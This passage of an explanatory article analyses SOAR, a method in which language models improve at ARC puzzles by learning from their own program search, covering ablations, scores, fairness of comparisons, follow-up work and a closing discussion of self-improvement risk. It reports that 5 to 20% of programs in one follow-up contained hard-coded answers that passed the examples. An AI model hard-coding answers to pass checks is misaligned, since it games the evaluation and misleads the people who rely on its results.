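CodeIt solved 59 of the 400 evaluation tasks, 40% more than the 42 it solved when Butt and colleagues turned relabelling off and trained only on programs that passed all the examples. Without relabelling, progress also stalled after about 30 of the 100 rounds. The same idea made much less difference in SOAR.

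### What each kind of training adds

Pourcel and colleagues tested the parts of SOAR separately on Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B. They measured the share of training tasks it solved, and left the evaluation tasks out so as not to fit the method to them. First they fine-tuned the model for sampling on different selections of its own programs and let it write 3,000 new ones per task:

| Training material | Training tasks solved |
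|---|---|
| none (original model) | 29.3% |
| correct programs only, no relabelling | 34.7% |
| 50 random programs, relabelled | 32.4% |
| 50 best programs, relabelled | 34.3% |
| 25 best and 25 worst, relabelled | 36.5% |

Correct programs alone, without any relabelling, give three-quarters of the improvement. Adding the mix of best and worst relabelled programs gains another 1.8 points, or about seven tasks out of 400. The other two ways of choosing relabelled programs did slightly worse than correct programs alone, so the benefit depends on which programs are chosen. The differences are small enough that repeating the experiment might well change the order.

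CodeIt probably gained more from relabelling because it had little else to learn from. Its small model rarely solved a task and was still learning the special language, so any program that ran was potentially useful training data. A 14-billion-parameter model can already write Python and solves enough tasks to supply many correct programs.

Refinement training had a much larger effect. The researchers kept the original model for sampling and changed only the model that made the repairs. The share of tasks solved by the full search rose from 34.8% to 42.9%, a gain of eight points, from training data that contained no relabelled programs at all. They then tried other combinations:

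| Model that samples | Model that refines | Solved after sampling | Solved after full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 29.7% | 34.8% |
| original | trained to sample | 29.7% | 32.9% |
| original | trained to refine | 29.7% | 42.9% |
| original | trained on both | 29.7% | 44.0% |
| trained to sample | trained to refine | 36.5% | 43.9% |
| trained to refine | original | 39.2% | 39.9% |
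| trained on both | trained on both | 39.8% | 44.4% |

A single model trained on both skills does best, and the researchers conclude that learning each one helps with the other. But while a model trained only to refine also became better at sampling, and at 39.2% beat the model trained only to sample, the model trained only to sample became worse at refining. Better sampling also adds very little once refining is good. Using the jointly trained model for both tasks gives 44.4%, and using it only to refine, with the original model still sampling, gives 44.0%.

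These percentages come from the same tasks that supplied the training data, so a model may do better partly by remembering programs that an earlier search found. They are therefore more useful for comparing the variants than for judging how much SOAR improves on unfamiliar tasks.

### Scores on the evaluation tasks

The evaluation tasks are a better test of that. The table compares a full search by each original model with one by the same model after all the training, including the two test-time rounds. Each search is limited to 6,000 programs per task.

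| Model | Original model | After SOAR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 14.25% | 36.25% | 22.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 19.87% | 42.75% | 22.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 25.25% | 44.38% | 19.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 25.62% | 44.88% | 19.3 |
| Mistral-Large-2 (123B) | 26.25% | 45.50% | 19.3 |

The smallest model went from 57 solved tasks to 145, well above the largest model's starting score. Every model improved substantially, including Mistral-Large-2, which comes from a different company and had different training data. On the training tasks, four rounds of search and learning raised the five models' scores by 19 to 27 points, and Pourcel and colleagues report that the models together solved 80% of these tasks.

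When all five models vote together on the evaluation tasks, with up to 30,000 programs per task, they solve 52%. At least one program produced the right grid for 57.25% of the tasks, so in about one task in twenty the models found the answer but the vote failed to pick it. *ARC Prize 2025* describes SOAR as improving performance "by up to 52%", but 52% is the final score, and no single model gained more than 23 points. It was a strong result for downloadable models in 2025, though *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a later program-synthesis system at 77.1%, and another system, which evolves plain-English instructions instead of Python programs, at 79.6%.

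## How much of SOAR's gain is self-improvement, and where does it stop?

SOAR raised the smallest model's score on the evaluation tasks by 22 points, but probably only about six of those points came from programs that the model had written itself. Pourcel and colleagues report two intermediate scores for each model, one after training on programs from its own search and one after training on a selection from everything that all five models had written. Together with the first and last scores, they split the gain into three steps:

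| Model | Untrained | Own programs | Pooled programs | After test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 14.25% | 19.9% | 33.0% | 36.25% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 19.87% | 24.5% | 39.1% | 42.75% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 25.25% | 28.0% | 41.1% | 44.38% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 25.62% | 34.6% | 39.8% | 44.88% |
| Mistral-Large-2 (123B) | 26.25% | 28.5% | 40.1% | 45.50% |

The 7B model gained about 6 points from its own programs, 13 from the pool and 3 from test-time training. Mistral-Large-2 gained about 2, 12 and 5 points from the same three sources. The pool accounts for roughly 60 to 70% of the total gain in every model except Qwen-2.5-72B.

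This breakdown is best treated as approximate, partly because Pourcel and colleagues don't state how many attempts per task they used for the two middle columns. The pooled column probably used 6,000, like the outer columns, because the gain from test-time training would then be 3.3 to 5.4 points, close to the three to five they describe. There is no similar evidence for the own-programs column. If those models made fewer attempts, their own programs helped more than the table suggests.

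The other problem is that the two middle columns differ both in which models wrote the programs and in which rounds the programs came from. The own-programs column uses second-round data, whereas the pool covers every round, so some of the jump may come from the later rounds. Training each model on all of its own programs would separate the two effects, but Pourcel and colleagues don't report that experiment.

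"Self-improving" describes the group of five models better than any one member. Training a small model on a larger one's output is a familiar technique called distillation, and the 7B model learned partly from models up to 17 times its size. But distillation can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-Large-2 was the largest of the five and still gained nearly 12 points. Pourcel and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes solve tasks that larger ones miss, and they call diversity across models a key driver of the gains. The group improved without a stronger model to copy or human-written solutions, but a single model working alone seems to have gained only two to nine points before test-time training.

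### Are the comparisons fair?

To test whether SOAR does better simply because it uses more computing power, Pourcel and colleagues first estimated how much computation its training adds. For a model with *N* parameters that writes programs of *T* tokens (word fragments), training on 100 programs per task takes about 6*N* × 100*T* = 600*NT* operations. Writing 6,000 programs takes 2*N* × 6,000*T* = 12,000*NT*, so training adds only 5% to the computation for a search. They then gave the untrained 7B model 12,600 attempts per task, enough to match two searches of 6,000 plus the training between them. The model with one round of training still did far better.

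This is good evidence that training helps more than extra searching, though it covers only the smallest model and the first round. The paper's main text also applies the result to the evaluation tasks, while the captions in its appendix refer to the training tasks. The model had already trained on programs written for the training tasks, which gives it an advantage it wouldn't have on new tasks.

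The full procedure takes many more attempts. In each of four rounds, five models each make up to 6,000 attempts on each of 400 training tasks, for a total of up to 48 million. That is a small number per task if the trained models go on to solve a great many tasks, but spread over the 400 evaluation tasks it would be up to 120,000 each. The 52% score also involves more searching than the 30,000 attempts per task counted in the vote. By the final vote, each model has searched every evaluation task three times, so the five models together have made up to 90,000 attempts per task.

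Two researchers who spent three months trying to extend SOAR make a related criticism in Trelis' *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*. With 32 attempts per task, Mistral-Large-2 scores 26% before test-time training and about 41% after one round. This comparison overstates the benefit of training, because the programs the model trained on came from 6,000 earlier attempts at the same tasks. Trelis argues that test-time training mostly makes rare correct answers more common. It raises pass@1 but does little to increase the number of tasks solved in a thousand attempts. Anyone who has already made those thousand attempts has the rare answers without training.

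The criticism is persuasive for the last three to five points of SOAR's gain. It doesn't apply to the larger gain before them, which came from training on a separate set of 400 tasks. At that stage the model hadn't yet searched for answers to the evaluation tasks, so it couldn't have stored them. It must have become better at writing and repairing these programs more generally.

The comparison with commercial models is much less fair. Pourcel and colleagues write that their 7B model outperforms o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and Claude-4-Sonnet from Anthropic. However, the commercial models had one attempt per task:

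| System | Attempts per task | Evaluation tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 1 | 20.75% |
| o3-mini | 1 | 33.00% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1 | 38.25% |
| SOAR, 7B model | 6,000 | 36.25% |
| SOAR, Mistral-Large-2 | 6,000 | 45.50% |
| Ryan Greenblatt's search with GPT-4o | 8,160 | 42.00% |
| BARC, trained on synthetic tasks | 20,000 | 38.00% |
| SOAR, all five models | 30,000 | 52.00% |

Pourcel and colleagues say they couldn't afford to run the full search with commercial models. Counting attempts is also slightly unfair to SOAR, because a reasoning model may work through a problem at length before it answers, whereas SOAR's models write their programs straight away.

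Greenblatt's result is a better comparison because it came from a commercial model with thousands of attempts and no fine-tuning. The 7B model falls short of it, the 14B model roughly matches it at 42.75%, and the three larger ones beat it. They also beat BARC, which relied heavily on human-written material and a commercial model. So SOAR beats earlier program-writing systems even without pooling its five models, though pooling increases its lead.

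### Slower gains and less variety

After four rounds, all five models were still improving on the training tasks, but by less each time. Some of the remaining failures came from the vote, and better selection could fix those without further learning. If SOAR had always picked the right grid when at least one program produced it, the models' scores on the training tasks would have been 9.5 points higher on average.

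Pourcel and colleagues think a lack of variety in the programs is one likely bottleneck for the unsolved tasks. They measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of programs written for the same task. On tasks that SOAR solved, variety fell steadily from round to round. On unsolved tasks, it dropped after the first round and then levelled off.

One correct program is enough to solve a task, but when the model converges on solved tasks, its training examples become less varied with each round, because many of them come from programs for those tasks. Pourcel and colleagues suggest that hindsight relabelling preserved variety on the unsolved tasks, since it turns different failures into different training examples. They didn't measure variety without relabelling, however, and variety may have lasted simply because the model had no correct program to converge on.

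Some of the repetition was there before any training. In *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, Barbadillo (2025) tried the untrained Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B on ARC tasks and found that it soon began repeating its outputs. When he showed it earlier solutions and asked for something different, it often copied them.

### Attempts to take SOAR further

Guillermo Barbadillo entered the 2025 ARC Prize contest with much the same idea as SOAR's test-time rounds. He first tried it on a toy problem, with a small model that had learned to write code for pictures with up to five shapes. By training on its own relabelled failures, the model learned to reproduce pictures with more than 100 shapes. Barbadillo reports that for one of these pictures, the original model would have failed however many attempts it made. This is a counterexample to the view that test-time training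 only makes rare successes common. But drawing is an unusually favourable case, because a picture with 30 correct squares is a step towards one with 100, whereas an ARC program that applies the wrong rule may not be a step towards the right one.

He then tested relabelling on ARC-AGI-1 with a model from the BARC project, which had already trained on hundreds of thousands of synthetic tasks. Every version had 512 attempts per task:

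| Procedure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 512 attempts, no training | 23.3% |
| training once, after 256 attempts | 26.0% |
| training after every 128 attempts | 28.3% |

The five-point gain independently supports relabelling and is close to what SOAR gains from its test-time rounds. The number of attempts is the same in each case, but the amount of computing is not, because Barbadillo fine-tuned the model separately for every task. He also expects the gain to shrink with fewer attempts. On ARC-AGI-2, the BARC model solved 0.8% of the public evaluation tasks without test-time training, and his combination of search and learning solved none of the private ones.

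Trelis worked more directly from SOAR but had little more success. It scored 1.67%, equivalent to two tasks out of 120, on the unpublished semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. The researchers tried three mixtures of correct, partly correct and incorrect programs as training data, but could not tell whether relabelling helped. Asking a model to repair programs never worked better than using the same number of attempts to write new ones.

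They also found that 5 to 20% of the programs contained hard-coded answers. The simple filter that Pourcel and colleagues suggest would miss some of these, such as programs that store an answer in several separate blocks, so the researchers had to build a small classifier to find them. They gave such programs less weight in the vote instead of excluding them, because a few still produced correct answers.

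These results are weaker evidence against SOAR than they may seem. Contest rules limited each entry to 12 hours on four modest GPUs, so Trelis mostly used 4B and 8B models. Its best score came from a compressed copy of SOAR's 14B model, with 64 new programs and 32 repairs per task instead of 6,000 attempts. That run did no further training, so it tested a model SOAR had produced rather than the method of search and learning. Trelis also had very few good examples to train on, with fully correct programs for only eight of the 120 public evaluation tasks even after sampling from much stronger commercial models.

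The result for refinement is harder to interpret. According to Trelis, Pourcel said in conversation that refinement on ARC-AGI-1 needed models larger than about 14 billion parameters. But in the SOAR paper, using half the attempts for repairs more than doubled the untrained 7B model's score and raised the 14B model's from 12.63% to 19.87%. One explanation is that repair helps only after a long search, which Trelis estimates at hundreds or thousands of attempts per task, far more than it could afford. Barbadillo's model, with 128 attempts, didn't benefit from refinement either.

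### ARC after SOAR

When SOAR won its ARC Prize paper award, the contest had moved on to ARC-AGI-2, and that year's winning entry scored 24.03%. A year later, the benchmark is nearly solved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private tasks and that four teams passed 85%.

Some of the new systems still write and repair Python. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that write and test programs separately, while another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard with the same kind of graphics processors and the same 12-hour limit as Trelis. But it used a much newer open model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed heavily to make it fit. This suggests that writing programs was a sound approach to ARC-AGI-2, and that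 the models of 2025 were too weak or too slow for it.

Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) shows more clearly how much the underlying model matters. The same method of evolving programs scored 34% with open-weight models and 95% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. SOAR's own gains of 19 to 23 points, on an easier benchmark, are much smaller than that 61-point difference. Learning from search may still add something to a strong model. One of Frieder's submissions used weights trained by reinforcement learning, and the system records its agents' work for that kind of training, but Frieder credits the result to a combination of many choices.

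ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a September score of 62.7% for that model under the organisers' standard set-up. By December, according to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under the same conditions with 81.2%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, or 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. SOAR could not attempt these games without major changes, because they provide no example pairs for testing a program.

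The older scores also need some caution because the puzzles are well known, and models may have seen them in training. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a Gemini model that used ARC's colour names for the digits in a grid, though its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. SOAR's 52% is for public tasks, which had been online for years. But its models probably hadn't memorised many solutions, since before SOAR's training they solved only 1 to 2.5% of the tasks at the first attempt.

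### Would inventing new tasks help?

Pourcel and colleagues propose generating new problems as one way to restore variety, which would combine SOAR and ACES. Relabelling already creates new tasks, but only by changing the outputs. The input grids always come from the same few hundred ARC tasks, and the programs come from the model's attempts to solve them. A model that set its own problems could choose new inputs and aim for skills missing from the archive, or set problems for a second agent, as in Codeplay.

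Such a task would be easy to check, since running a program on new grids automatically produces correct outputs, but harder to make useful. Barbadillo wrote 32 generators that could produce endless practice tasks from about 40 basic operations, but models trained on them solved no real ARC tasks, which he blames on a lack of diversity. BARC did much better by starting with human-written code for 162 ARC tasks and asking language models to produce variations. The BARC model that Barbadillo tested solved about 22% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks with 512 attempts. This favours using language models to invent tasks, though BARC's success also depended on good human examples.

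Trelis tried something closer to having a model invent its own tasks, asking a language model to combine the solutions to two tasks into a new program. In a small test with a few thousand programs, training on the new programs helped no more than training on the original solutions. The researchers had kept the input grids fixed because it was difficult to invent a rule and suitable grids together. ACES's difficulty score could partly address this by removing tasks that are trivial or that no solver can solve. But more variety doesn't guarantee better training, as the first ACES fine-tuning experiment showed.

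Another proposal, which Pourcel makes in a post on the project, is to use SOAR outside ARC as a "drop-in upgrade" for systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which search for mathematical and algorithmic discoveries with a fixed language model. The researchers have tested SOAR only on ARC, and relabelling may not transfer easily. It works on ARC because a program that produces the wrong grid is a correct solution to a different ARC task, whereas a mediocre solution to an optimisation problem does not obviously solve any other problem worth learning from. Refinement training could transfer more easily, since it needs only pairs of worse and better programs. It was also the more effective half of SOAR's training.

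### The argument from slowing down

The SOAR paper ends with a short statement on risk, in which Pourcel and colleagues acknowledge that self-improving AI raises safety concerns. They note that their results show "clear performance slow downs rather than unbounded improvement", which they think suggests that their approach has inherent limits. But they add that the general principle could inspire more capable systems, and they call for safeguards and oversight.

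The observation is correct, and the difficulties that Barbadillo and Trelis had on ARC-AGI-2 are further evidence that this kind of loop doesn't improve without limit. But the experiments can't show that the limits are "inherent". Earlier in the same paper, Pourcel and colleagues leave open whether the limits are intrinsic or come from their method, and they list several ways to get past them. SOAR also had only 400 training tasks, and its models had together solved 80% of them. Progress on a fixed set of problems has to slow as the solvable ones run out, so the slowdown is weak evidence about a system that keeps inventing new problems, which Pourcel and colleagues propose to build next.

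SOAR controls little of the process, which is a better reason to think that SOAR itself is low-risk. People wrote the search procedure, chose the tasks and decided how to select the training data. The model writes short programs that transform grids, and it can't change how it learns. This reason would be weaker for a later system that made those decisions itself, even if its scores were still rising slowly.

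Pourcel and colleagues also present releasing their code as part of responsible development. Openness makes it easier for others to build on the method, including in ways its inventors might not like. It also allowed Trelis to run one of SOAR's models on ARC-AGI-2 and publish its poor results.
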